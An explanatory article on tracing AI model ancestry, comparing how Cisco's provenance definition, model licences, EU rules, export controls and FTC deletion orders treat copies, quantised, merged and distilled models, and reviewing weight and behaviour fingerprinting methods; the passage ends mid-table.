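
In April 2026 the technology company Cisco published the Model Provenance Constitution, a definition meant to lead any two reviewers to the same answer about a given pair of models. Cisco sells security products, and its free software for comparing models, the *Model Provenance Kit*, is part of its AI Defense range. The company therefore gains if customers come to see a model's ancestry as a security risk.

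According to Cisco, two models are linked only if a causal chain of derivation connects their trained weights. Any one of five conditions is enough:

| Condition | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Direct descent | training that starts from the parent's checkpoint |
| Indirect descent | distillation from a teacher |
| Mechanical transformation | quantisation, merging, changing the file format, or pruning (removing some weights) |
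| Identity | a byte-for-byte copy |
| Transitivity | any chain of the other four |

The Constitution also lists nine ways developers derive one model from another in practice: copying or reformatting, fine-tuning, continuing the main training on new text, changing the vocabulary, distillation, changing the structure while keeping some weights, quantisation and other compression, adding an adapter, and merging.

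Eight exclusions cover similarities that don't count as derivation:

- one team reproduces another's design and trains it from scratch, as with OpenLLaMA and Llama 2
- two models belong to one family but differ in size
- two models belong to one family but learned from different text
- two training runs start from the same random seed
- separate teams arrive at similar designs
- two models happen to have the same dimensions
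- two models split text into the same vocabulary
- two models have the same training objective

Without these exclusions, a licence on one model could extend to every model with the same architecture. An exclusion only means that the similarity doesn't by itself make a model derived. For example, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller relative of its Muse Spark, in August 2026. Verdict reports that Meta trained it on Muse Spark's output probabilities, so distillation links the two despite the exclusion for different sizes.

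Transitivity can carry a link through several companies. NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B is an example from Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don’t have passports*, a report by Cisco and the fingerprinting company VAIL. NVIDIA trained the model from a DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek had trained from one of Alibaba's Qwen models:

```
AceReason-Nemotron-7B        -->  DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B
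DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B  -->  Qwen
```

### Evidence, and what happens without it

To label a pair of models as linked, a reviewer needs one of three kinds of evidence: documents from the releasing organisation that name the parent and the method; a direct check of the weights that confirms the link, such as comparing the two files layer by layer or repeating the derivation; or outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. Similar names and architectures are not enough, and neither are statistically similar weights, although Chang and colleagues found that fingerprints broadly agreed with documented ancestry.

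If the evidence is unclear, the reviewer must label the models independent. Cisco defends this default by arguing that a false link can lead to an accusation of breaking a licence or to a security alert, whereas manual reviews and licence audits can still catch a missed link.

That is reasonable for public accusations, but it is a poor default for access control. Classified documents stay restricted when there is doubt. Under Cisco's default, a developer who hides a model's parent benefits from the missing evidence. Distillation is the easiest derivation to hide, because the developer can leave the teacher unnamed and a layer-by-layer comparison is useless if the teacher and student have different structures. Most undisclosed students would therefore count as independent unless an outside researcher could show otherwise.

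### Distillation and synthetic text

Chang and colleagues state that formal distillation is a link between two models under the Constitution, but training on synthetic data alone "currently is not". Synthetic data is material generated by a model, such as its answers. The distinction is hard to maintain because training on a teacher model's text can have the same aim as training on its probabilities.

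Suppose a teacher completes "The meeting is on" with "Tuesday" 70 per cent of the time and "Wednesday" 30 per cent. A trainer with access to the probabilities can give the student both numbers at once. A trainer with only the text sees "Tuesday" in about 70 answers out of 100, and the student learns nearly the same proportions. In general, let p(w) be the teacher's probability for the next word w, and q(w) the student's. Training reduces one of these two quantities:

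```
from probabilities:   − Σ p(w) × log q(w)      summed over every possible w
from text:            − log q(w*)              for the word w* the teacher chose
```

If the teacher samples w* from its own probabilities and the trainer keeps every answer, the average of the second quantity over many answers equals the first. Training on text is less efficient because each answer contains less information, but it moves the student towards the same result.

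DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning a Qwen model on text that its larger model, DeepSeek-R1, had generated. DeepSeek calls this distillation, but the method was ordinary training on synthetic text. The model is clearly linked to Qwen, but whether it is also linked to DeepSeek-R1 depends on what "formal" means.

There are at least three ways to define formal distillation. A definition that requires the use of the teacher's probabilities is clear, but it omits most copying from commercial services that return only text. Under a definition based on intent to imitate the teacher, two developers could run identical training on identical files and only one of them would count as distilling. A definition based on how much of the training data came from the teacher requires somebody to choose a percentage.

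Treating every model trained on synthetic text as derived would cause label creep. Public websites now contain a lot of text written by language models, so almost any new model could inherit restrictions from several earlier ones. Cisco lists synthetic data among the questions it expects to revisit.

A separate kind of arrow in the derivation graph seems to be a better solution. Chang and colleagues already treat "model-mediated training influence" as its own category, covering models that generate training data, grade answers or write criticisms. The graph could record that 40 per cent of a model's fine-tuning text came from a particular teacher, and each policy could specify whether that is enough to make the model a derived one. Reviewers would no longer have to agree on a single boundary, but they would still need a developer willing to report the figure.

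### Two licences

A model that anyone may download can still have licence restrictions. The two licences below have different rules for training on a model's outputs. Suppose a developer, Maya, asks a language model to write 100,000 customer-service conversations and trains her own model on them.

The Open RAIL-M licence from BigScience (2022), a collaborative research project, defines derivatives broadly. They include modified versions, works based on the model, and any other model created by transferring patterns from its weights, internal activations or outputs "to cause the other model to perform similarly". The licence names distillation and training on synthetic data as examples. If Maya uses the original's outputs to train a chatbot that answers as the original does, her chatbot is a derivative. A small program trained on those outputs to sort complaints by subject may not be one,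 because it doesn't behave like the original.

The test therefore depends partly on Maya's purpose, which may not be clear from comparing the two models. A draft clause discussed in *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, has a similar condition.

If her model is a derivative, Maya must include 13 use restrictions in any agreement covering it and require her users to comply. These include bans on giving medical advice and on fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. She can otherwise choose her own terms. This is close to the join rule, since each person in the chain can add restrictions but can't remove the original ones. The restrictions also cover wrappers, because offering the model as an online service counts as distribution.

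Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to create, train or improve another AI model, and then distributes that model, to begin its name with "Llama". This requirement does not depend on purpose. Maya would have to rename the chatbot, and also the program that sorts complaints if it counts as an AI model. Training on Llama's answers alone would not require her to pass on use limits.

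Anyone who distributes Llama itself, a derivative work or a product that contains either must also include the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that a model trained only on synthetic text from Llama doesn't need the notice, since it may not be based on Llama or contain it. The page adds that the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences prohibited using outputs to train other models, but that Meta has allowed this since Llama 3.1.

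The agreement doesn't define "derivative work", a term from copyright law. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), guidance from the law firm Cooley, notes that the term has traditionally covered creative works made directly from other creative works, and that how it applies to trained models depends on the facts of each case. A fine-tuned copy of Llama seems much more likely to qualify than a student model that contains none of Llama's weights.

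The naming duty also appears to end after one generation. Suppose Maya names her chatbot "Llama Support", and another developer, Omar, trains a model on its answers. Those answers are outputs of Maya's model, not of Llama, so the clause doesn't clearly apply to Omar. Under Open RAIL-M, Maya must bind her users to the use restrictions, but whether they cover Omar's model may depend on how her licence defines a derivative. If he found the answers on a public website and never accepted any licence, it would be hard to hold him to the licence terms.

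Revocation is limited too. If Meta ends the agreement because Maya has broken it, she must delete "the Llama Materials", defined as Llama 4, its documentation and any part of them. That covers her copy of Llama and perhaps a fine-tuned version, but probably not a student model trained on text that Llama generated. BigScience reserves the right to restrict prohibited uses remotely, but it would need a technical means of doing so once the weights were on Maya's computer.

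An owner can also release a derived model on less restrictive terms. According to Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that doesn't limit use or require later models to have "Llama" in their names. This is a form of declassification, but Muse Glimmer is still derived from Muse Spark.

Developers can also rely on laws about how someone obtained their model's outputs. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a newsletter article, argues that copyright doesn't protect a model's answers because they have no human author, but that trade secret law may apply to a developer who obtained them improperly. On this view, the law could treat two identical student models differently because one developer broke the terms of service and the other didn't.

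### The EU's one-third rule

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks) must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on when someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider too.

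The main test is how much computation the modification took. A modifier becomes a provider if the modification used more than one third of the computation that trained the original model. If training took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, for example, the threshold is 10²⁴. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead:

| Original model | Fixed threshold for the modification |
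|---|---|
| General-purpose | one third of 10²³, about 3.3 × 10²² operations |
| General-purpose with systemic risk | one third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |

The Act classifies the most capable models as posing systemic risk, and their providers have additional safety duties. When a company becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model by modifying it, its duties cover only the modification, so it documents its own changes and the data it added.

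A licence on derivatives applies to a model because it resembles or contains its parent, whereas the EU rule applies because the modifier has changed the parent a great deal. Quantising, merging and training an adapter usually take far less than a third of the original computation, so the people who do them rarely become providers.

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the guidelines don't settle who must make sure that a modification below the threshold complies with the Act, and that possibly nobody has to update the model's documentation. Orrick points out that fine-tuning on new data can change a model's biases and risks. The amount of computation is a weak guide to those changes, since a short training run can remove a safety restriction.

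Small changes can also accumulate. If ten companies in turn each add training worth 10 per cent of the original computation, the total doubles, though no company passes the one-third threshold. A derivation graph could show the total if each company recorded the computation it added.

### Export controls on weights

Export rules have mostly used a model's size or ability to decide what needs a licence. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department created a category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of advanced models. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that exporters would need a licence to send the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to any destination, and that officials would presume against granting it. According to the official summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025),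 the department's export-control agency, the control covered only certain closed-weight models, whose developers have not published the weights.

A quantised copy would probably still have been controlled, because rounding the weights doesn't change how much computation produced them. But the restriction did not pass from teacher to student, so a distilled student trained with 10²⁴ operations, a hundred times below the threshold, would not have been controlled even if it kept much of its teacher's ability.

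The rule did track derivation through hardware. Developers in other countries often train models on chips made with US technology, so the department added a provision that extended the control to certain closed models produced abroad. The provision covered these models because of the chips used to train them, whether or not they were derived from an American model.

Exporters never had to comply with the control on weights. The rule, published on 15 January, gave them 120 days to comply, until 15 May. On 13 May, the Commerce Department said it intended to rescind and replace the rule, according to Baker Botts' *AI Legal Watch* (2025).

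China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes a draft under which companies would need licences to export the core technology of a large model that meets any of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers in a model, mostly weights)
- it has a "global leading capability", which the draft explains as a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations

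The core technology includes weights, key checkpoints, source code, architecture design and methods for making training more efficient. Officials are taking comments for a month, so the final rules may differ. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

ChinaTalk cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, while four had passed two trillion parameters. The choice of measure affects which derived models the rule would cover. Quantisation leaves the parameter count unchanged, so a quantised copy would still meet the size test. Pruning and distillation can produce a model with fewer than two trillion parameters. A small distilled model might still need a licence if it ranked among the top ten, and ChinaTalk notes that a top-ten place in one narrow ranking, such as training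 efficiency, could be enough.

The draft also appears to cover earlier versions of a model. If a model passes the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, its key checkpoints are on the list, even those saved before it reached the threshold. Under the US rule, those earlier checkpoints would have fallen below the limit.

The Chinese controls exempt technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. If a company privately fine-tunes a public model with more than two trillion parameters, most of the technology is public but the new weights are not. A rule based on derivation would need to specify whether the fine-tuned model is also exempt.

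### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has treated models as derived from the data used to train them. An early example is its 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. According to the FTC, Everalbum combined faces from its users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition. The company had to delete photos from deactivated accounts, along with any models or algorithms developed wholly or partly with users' face data.

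In 2022 the FTC obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app for children. The FTC alleged that the company had collected children's data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any models or algorithms built wholly or partly from it.

The phrase "wholly or partly" makes these orders as strict as the join rule. The company can't keep a model by showing that the unlawful data had little effect on it, and the wording has no exception for differential privacy. With a good record of training data, the company could show which models never used the unlawful data and keep them. Without one, it might have to delete those models too.

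Later orders covered more kinds of material and more of the parties holding it. In 2023 the FTC required Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, to delete data, models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that Ring had reviewed unlawfully. Later that year, the FTC's settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required the company to delete images from a face-recognition system and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. To comply with such an order, a company needs to know how it made its models and who received them.

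Whether the wording covers student models is less certain. If Everalbum had trained a second face-recognition model only on the first one's outputs, the second would never have processed a user's photo directly. But excluding it would let companies easily evade the order by distilling the unlawful model, deleting it and keeping the student. The FTC would have a good argument that the student was developed partly from the photos, though indirectly.

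### Seven objects under each text

The table applies all these definitions to seven objects, on the assumption that each text covers the original model. For the licences, the original is available under that licence, and the other models are distributed. For the EU rule, the original is a general-purpose model that somebody else modifies. For the export rules, the original is unpublished and above a threshold. For the FTC orders, a company trained the original on unlawfully held data and made the other six objects itself, without using that data again. "Judged alone" means that the rule applies its thresholds to the new model and ignores the original.

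| Object | Constitution | Open RAIL-M | Llama 4 licence | EU guidelines | US rule, 2025 | China's draft | FTC orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Quantised copy | yes | yes | yes | no | probably | probably | yes |
| Adapter without its base model | yes | probably | probably | rarely | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Merge | yes | yes | yes | rarely | probably | probably | yes |
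| Distilled student | yes | yes | name only | judged alone | judged alone | judged alone | arguable |
| Model trained on synthetic text | no | if meant to behave similarly | name only | judged alone | judged alone | judged alone | arguable |
| Independent model, same architecture | no | no | no | judged alone | judged alone | judged alone | no |
| **Consequence of a yes** | none by itself | pass on use limits | include licence, notice and name | document the changes | get an export licence | get an export licence | delete it |

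The adapter is a hard case for export rules because it is small and took little computation to train, so an exporter could argue that it falls below every threshold. But if the buyer already has the base model, the adapter may supply the ability that the government wanted to restrict. An export rule would work better if regulators assessed the adapter together with the model it modifies.

China's draft complicates the last object because it lists architecture design as a controlled technology. The draft does not obviously apply to a developer abroad who designs a similar model without help. But if a Chinese company sends that developer an unpublished design, the design may need a licence, even though no weights cross the border.

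A graph that records only which model came from which is not enough to answer most of the questions in the table. Chang and colleagues suggest a model bill of materials, a list of components that would include base checkpoints, merges, teachers, synthetic-data generators and licences. Applying the EU rule would also require recording the computation used at each step, and applying Open RAIL-M would require recording the developer's purpose in training on another model's outputs. Computation can be measured, but the developer usually has to state the purpose and may have a reason to misstate it.

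## Public model repositories: access gates, declared parents and fingerprints

Public repositories already let uploaders record one item in a model's bill of materials, the model it came from. Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish AI models, hosts more than 2 million of them. Each model has a repository that holds its weights and a description called a model card. The uploader can name the parent model on the card and can put a gate on the repository to control who downloads the files. A gate works like the permission list on the takeover report and has the same gap.

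### Gates on repositories

Hugging Face's *Gated models* defines a gated model as one whose author has turned on access requests. To get the files, a user must agree to share their username and email address with the author, who can ask further questions. Access goes only to individuals, not to whole organisations. Authors can approve requests by hand or automatically, and can reject an approved user at any time. Hugging Face also lets a publisher put one gate on a collection of repositories. Meta's *Hugging Face*, a guide to downloading Llama, describes a gate with manual review, where the user fills in a form, accepts the licence and waits up to a few days for approval.

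Suppose Maya is granted access to a gated model, quantises it and uploads the smaller file to her own repository. Unless she gates that repository too, Omar can download the quantised model without requesting access. If the original model's author later removes Maya from the approved users, she and Omar both keep their copies.

Maya may not have broken any rule. The Llama 4 licence described earlier, for example, doesn't require adding a gate. A gate on a model with such a licence mostly records who agreed to the terms. A missing gate matters more for early research models, which Hugging Face describes as a common use of gates, because a single ungated copy ends the restricted period.

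A repository site could make gates follow derived models by reading the parent field and applying the parent's gate to the new repository. This would be the join rule, so access to a merged model would require approval from each parent's authors. But an uploader could avoid the gate by leaving the field empty.

### A parent field that nobody checks

The parent field is weak evidence even without such an incentive. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field is optional, that the uploader fills it in, and that no mechanism checks it. An uploader may forget the field or enter the wrong model by mistake, and someone else may upload the files again without the original card. Cisco warns that a card can also claim a model was trained from scratch when it is a modified copy of another.

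One empty field can disconnect a whole branch of the derivation graph. Suppose Maya fine-tunes a model and names its parent, Omar fine-tunes Maya's model and names nothing, and a third developer, Priya, builds on Omar's model and names it correctly:

```
Priya's model  -->  Omar's model
Omar's model        (no parent given)
Maya's model   -->  original model
```

Priya has done everything right, but she can't trace her model to the original or find the original's licence. The original's developer can find Maya's model by searching for repositories that name the original as their parent, but that search won't find Omar's or Priya's. If the original licence requires every later developer to pass on its use limits, Priya may break that licence without knowing it exists.

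Large developers report little work on tracing models after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and found no mention of watermarks or other tracing methods. Some developers may use such methods without reporting them.

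### Reproducing a quantised file

An outsider can check a quantised model's declared parent exactly. Quantisation is a fixed calculation, so anyone with the original weights and the same settings should be able to repeat it and get an identical file. A match would show that the published file came from those weights and that nobody had altered it. A digital signature proves only who published the file, since a dishonest publisher can sign an altered one.

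Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated how many popular quantised models allow this check. They took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories, as of August 2026, for models in GGUF, a file format widely used to run models on personal computers. They excluded two that had no GGUF weight file. In each of the remaining 198, they chose one file and looked for four things:

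- the weights before quantisation
- the version of the quantisation software
- any calibration file, which records how important each weight is
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings behind the software

None of the 198 had all four. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its own. The model cards didn't fill the gap. Nineteen gave the software version and one gave some build settings, but none gave the full environment. Many more repositories passed looser tests:

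| Test | Repositories that passed |
|---|---|
| All four inputs are on record | 0 of 198 |
| The repository has the full-precision weights, and any calibration file is available | 111 of 198 |
| The same, but weights in the declared parent's repository also count | 148 of 198 |

The figure of 148 is an upper limit. If somebody fine-tuned a model before quantising it, they may have declared the original model as the parent, and quantising the original would give a different file from theirs.

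The zero therefore measures what publishers and the file format record, not whether anyone knows where these models came from. Some of the files can be reproduced by guessing the missing settings. Liu and Tsai tried this with eight files from four of the repositories, all by one publisher whose cards gave the software version. Using only the cards, they reproduced one file. With two more facts, they reproduced seven on ordinary PC processors and five on an Apple computer.

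One missing fact was the precision of each table of weights. The publisher had kept some tables at higher precision, although the common label "Q4_K_M" suggests 4-bit weights throughout. The other missing fact was whether the compiler had combined a multiplication and an addition into one step. The combined step rounds once instead of twice, and this tiny difference can change the scale factor chosen for a block of weights. Turning off this compiler option made the quantisation results match across most of the files and machines tested. On one model, turning it off had no measurable effect on quality.

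The calibration file was harder to recreate. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text and got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the 335 tables in the quantised model. A publisher who wants others to be able to check a quantised model must therefore supply the calibration file itself, not just the text used to calculate it.

Byte-for-byte agreement seems too strict for deciding whether two models are related, but it is the right standard for showing that nobody tampered with the result. If honest rebuilds differ, small malicious changes can go unnoticed among the differences. Debian, a free operating system, has made more than 96 per cent of its packages reproducible in tests, so the standard is achievable for software. Adding a build record to GGUF would take little work and let outsiders verify many of these declared parents.

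### Comparing weights block by block

If a model card names no parent, an investigator can compare the model with likely parents. A hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can find exact copies, but changing a single weight changes the hash. To find fine-tuned and quantised models, the investigator needs a fingerprint that stays nearly the same when the weights change.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, describe a fingerprint called a centred residual signature. Most language models consist of a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. The method uses two tables of weights in each block. One, W_in, transforms the input, and the other, W_out, turns the result into the correction. The comparison has six steps:

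1. For each block, multiply the two tables to get a square table, M = W_out × W_in.
2. Find the average of the numbers on M's diagonal and subtract it from each of them. Training produces a similar diagonal pattern in unrelated models, so this part says nothing about ancestry.
3. Write the remaining numbers as a list and scale the list to length 1. This is the block's signature.
4. Compare the signatures of two blocks by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. Identical signatures give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.
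5. Match each block in one model with a block in the other so that the total is as high as possible, then take the average.
6. Compare this average with the scores of models known to be independent. Call the two models related only if their score is higher than all of those.

A small invented example shows why the second step is needed. Model A has one block, model B is a fine-tuned copy of A, and somebody trained model C independently:

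```
M for A:   −5   1      M for B:   −5   1      M for C:   −3   2
            2  −3                  3  −3                  0  −5
```

The diagonal average is −4 in all three. Subtracting it leaves (−1, 1, 2, 1) for A, (−1, 1, 3, 1) for B and (1, 2, 0, −1) for C.

| Comparison | Similarity before subtracting | Similarity after subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, related | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| A and C, independent | 0.83 | 0 |

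The example exaggerates the effect. In one of Thakur and Khoury's tests, the second step cut the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

The method was tested on 52 pairs of small networks and 45 pairs of small language models. Across both tests, 51 pairs were related and 46 were unrelated. The related models included fine-tuned, pruned and quantised versions, and the unrelated ones included distilled students. In both tests, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. Among the language models, the lowest score for a related pair was 0.855, after pruning had removed 70 per cent of the weights, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.004.

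They also compared Llama 2 with ten public models of the same dimensions. Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995, the chatbot Vicuna 0.996 and the programming model CodeLlama 0.336. The remaining seven, which other teams trained independently, all scored 0.0004 or less.

Comparing the weights directly also separated the pairs perfectly in both main tests. But when someone had disguised a model without changing what it did, simpler comparisons became less reliable, while the signature stayed the same under the disguises tested. Thakur and Khoury don't claim that the signature would survive every attempt to disguise a model.

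The method needs both sets of weights, and the models must have the same number of blocks and the same width. It also needs independent models of that design to set the threshold, and these may be scarce. If the suspect scores higher than all n independent models, the formal guarantee is that an unrelated model would do so with a probability of at most 1 in n + 1. Seven models give a guarantee of 1 in 8, and a guarantee of 1 in 100 would take 99 models. The gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 is much stronger evidence than the 1 in 8 guarantee alone, but other model families may not produce such a clear gap.

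### How fingerprints survive further training

*AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several fingerprints on models descended from Llama 2. CodeLlama's lower score reflects its long additional training on code. Training length is measured in tokens, the pieces into which a language model divides text.

| Descendant of Llama 2 | Further training, in tokens | A weight-based fingerprint | Attention fingerprint |
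|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chinese LLaMA 2 | 13 billion | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.51 | 0.99 |

The attention fingerprint measures how a model distributes its attention among the words of a prompt. The investigator gives each model pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect", and records how the attention shifts. If the shifts are similar across 60 pairs, the models probably share an ancestor. The method requires access to each model's internal calculations, so it doesn't work on a service that returns only text.

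The attention fingerprint performs better in this test, but a method can still work when its score falls. Thakur and Khoury's score of 0.336 for CodeLlama was more than 800 times the highest score of an independent model. The gap between the scores of related and unrelated models matters more than the score itself, and scores from different methods aren't comparable.

High scores can also have causes other than inherited weights. Zhang and colleagues tested FuseLLM, which combines the behaviour of Llama 2 with that of two other models without averaging their weights. FuseLLM's similarity to each of those two models was almost 0.8 by the attention fingerprint and almost zero by the weight-based fingerprint. The 0.8 scores are correct matches only if the investigator counts a model that learned from another model's outputs as derived from it.

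Cisco's Model Provenance Kit judges whether two models are related by comparing their weights in five ways. It compares the geometry of their embeddings (the vectors that represent words), the sizes of those embeddings, the weights of their normalization layers (which rescale data between steps), how the size of the weights varies from block to block, and the weights themselves. The kit also compares vocabularies, but leaves them out of its verdict because unrelated models often share one.

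In Cisco's own test, the kit misclassified 4 of 111 pairs. All four involved extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. According to Cisco, the kit's first stage can classify two models as related if their architecture specifications are identical. This seems to conflict with Cisco's Constitution, which does not count a shared architecture as evidence of derivation, so the weight comparison is a better basis for judging whether models are related.

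### Direction of descent

Thakur and Khoury's score is the same in whichever order two models are compared, so it can't show whether A came from B or B from A. Both might also have come from a third model. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public Llama model on confidential data and keeps the result secret. If Omar independently fine-tunes the same public model, the two results will match, although he has never had access to the company's version. Upload dates don't settle which model came from which, because a secret original may never appear on a public site.

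Ogawa and colleagues try to recover the direction without reading the weights. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the answers in its training examples, and their method, TRACE-Edge, relies on this effect. A child model usually inherits its parent's increase and adds one of its own.

Suppose an investigator knows that R is the original model and wants to place A and B. The investigator gives each model sample questions with the correct answers and measures the average log-probability it assigns to the words of those answers. Higher numbers, closer to zero, mean a better fit:

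| Model | Maths | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| A | −1.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| B | −1.1 | −1.2 | −2.0 |

For each possible parent and child, the method subtracts the parent's figures from the child's. If the proposed parent is correct, one task should show a large gain and the others almost no change. The score is

```
score = largest gain − larger of (second-largest gain, size of the largest loss)
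```

| Possible parent | Possible child | Changes in maths, translation, summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | A | +1.0, 0, 0 | 1.0 |
| R | B | +0.9, +0.8, 0 | 0.1 |
| A | B | −0.1, +0.8, 0 | 0.7 |
| B | A | +0.1, −0.8, 0 | −0.7 |

TRACE-Edge then finds the tree with the highest total score. Here, that tree has R as the parent of A and A as the parent of B, for a total of 1.7. Making both models children of R would give only 1.1. The method finds the direction between A and B because swapping them changes the score of their link from 0.7 to −0.7.

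Ogawa and colleagues built 25 small trees of seven or nine models from two Llama models and one Qwen model. TRACE-Edge identified the correct parent for 74 per cent of the models when it could use their training examples. Its accuracy fell to 56 per cent when it used similar examples that the models had not trained on. Random guessing would get about 17 per cent right in a seven-model tree.

A related method, TRACE-Set, lists the tasks each model seems to have learned, then looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter. It did better with the training examples, at 84 per cent, but worse without them, at 50 per cent. Without the training examples, neither method was reliable on the trees built from the largest base model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. TRACE-Edge found only 23 per cent of those parents, while declaring every model a child of the original would have been right 33 per cent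 of the time.

These conditions are easier than those on a public repository. The investigator knew the original model and every possible training task, the set contained every model in the tree, and each model had only one parent. A missing intermediate model or a merge breaks those assumptions. The strongest results also depend on training examples that an outside investigator usually doesn't have. The method would better suit a company that hired a contractor to fine-tune a model and supplied the examples itself.

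Weights can also show which of two related models came first. Ogawa and colleagues describe MoTHer, an earlier method that connects models with similar weights and uses the frequency of extreme values to decide their order. In their own model trees, comparing weights identified every parent-child pair but not which model was the parent.

| Method | What the investigator needs | Gives a direction? |
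|---|---|---|
| Parent field | a truthful uploader | yes |
| Centred residual signature | weights of both models | no |
| Attention fingerprint | internal calculations of both models | no |
| Cisco's kit | weights of both models | no |
| MoTHer | weights of every model in the tree | yes |
| TRACE-Edge | probabilities for chosen text | yes |

Developers can also prepare evidence in advance. Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *LineageMark*, propose that each developer in a chain add a private watermark to the weights and later check whether a derived model still contains it. The watermarks can identify contributors but not the order they worked in, and they don't help with models already in circulation.

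### Qwen's traces in NVIDIA's models

Chang and colleagues tested whether fingerprints agree with documented ancestry across companies. They chose NVIDIA's Nemotron models because NVIDIA documents their starting points. Some started from Alibaba's Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama models, and others from weights NVIDIA had trained itself.

The study used two fingerprints. Cisco's kit compared weights in a catalogue of 184 models. VAIL used a catalogue of 1,159, gave each model the same input, and summarised mathematically how the model turned it into output scores. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in the catalogue, 15 in Cisco's and 100 in VAIL's, and counted how many were Qwen models. They divided this share by Qwen's share of the whole catalogue, so a result of 1 means that Qwen models appeared about as often as chance would predict:

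| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Cisco: Qwen share of neighbours | Cisco: relative to catalogue | VAIL: Qwen share of neighbours | VAIL: relative to catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 1.74 | 28.1% | 1.89 |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 0.99 | 20.4% | 1.37 |
| Llama | 0% | 0 | 3.9% | 0.26 |
| All | 15.3% | 1.27 | 21.7% | 1.46 |

For models with Qwen ancestry, both results were clearly above 1, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 1.46 to 2.02 for Cisco and 1.53 to 2.24 for VAIL. For all Nemotron models together, VAIL's result was also above 1 (1.15 to 1.76), but Cisco's was inconclusive because its interval (0.99 to 1.56) included 1. Google's models showed no excess of Qwen neighbours on either measure, and Meta's had fewer than expected.

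Both fingerprints also put the three groups in the order expected from the documentation. To check whether this could be chance, the researchers shuffled the models among the groups 100,000 times. None of the shuffles matched the pattern in Cisco's data, and only one did in VAIL's. But several Nemotron models are close variants of one another, so the evidence is weaker than those figures suggest.

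The differences are also too small to identify a single model's parent. In Cisco's catalogue, Nemotron models with Qwen ancestry each had about three Qwen models among their 15 nearest neighbours, where chance would give about two. The Qwen share of neighbours ranged from 7 to 33 per cent across these models, the same range as for models built on NVIDIA's own weights. On VAIL's measure, at least one model with documented Qwen ancestry had no Qwen neighbours.

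Cisco's and VAIL's measures differ most informatively on the models that started from NVIDIA's own weights. On Cisco's measure, these models were no closer to Qwen than chance would predict, but on VAIL's they had 1.37 times the expected share of Qwen neighbours. NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to generate training data, so these models may have picked up some of Qwen's behaviour without inheriting its weights. FuseLLM shows a similar split between weights and attention patterns.

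Chang and colleagues caution that the two catalogues and fingerprints differ in other ways that could explain the result. The group also has only ten models in VAIL's catalogue, and the study didn't test whether its figure was reliably above 1. Even so, a behavioural match alone is a poor basis for claiming that a model contains another's weights. Such a match could matter more under a licence that covers training on outputs.

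The study depended on NVIDIA's detailed documentation to determine which group each model belonged to. The fingerprints were consistent with those groups but did not establish them. Cisco acknowledges that few developers disclose this much, and suggests using fingerprints to find models that need closer investigation.

### Searching a whole repository

Fingerprints are less convincing when an investigator has no particular suspect. Suppose a developer searches 10,000 public models for descendants of one protected model. Only 20 are true descendants. The fingerprint detects 95 per cent of descendants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

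| | Number | Flagged |
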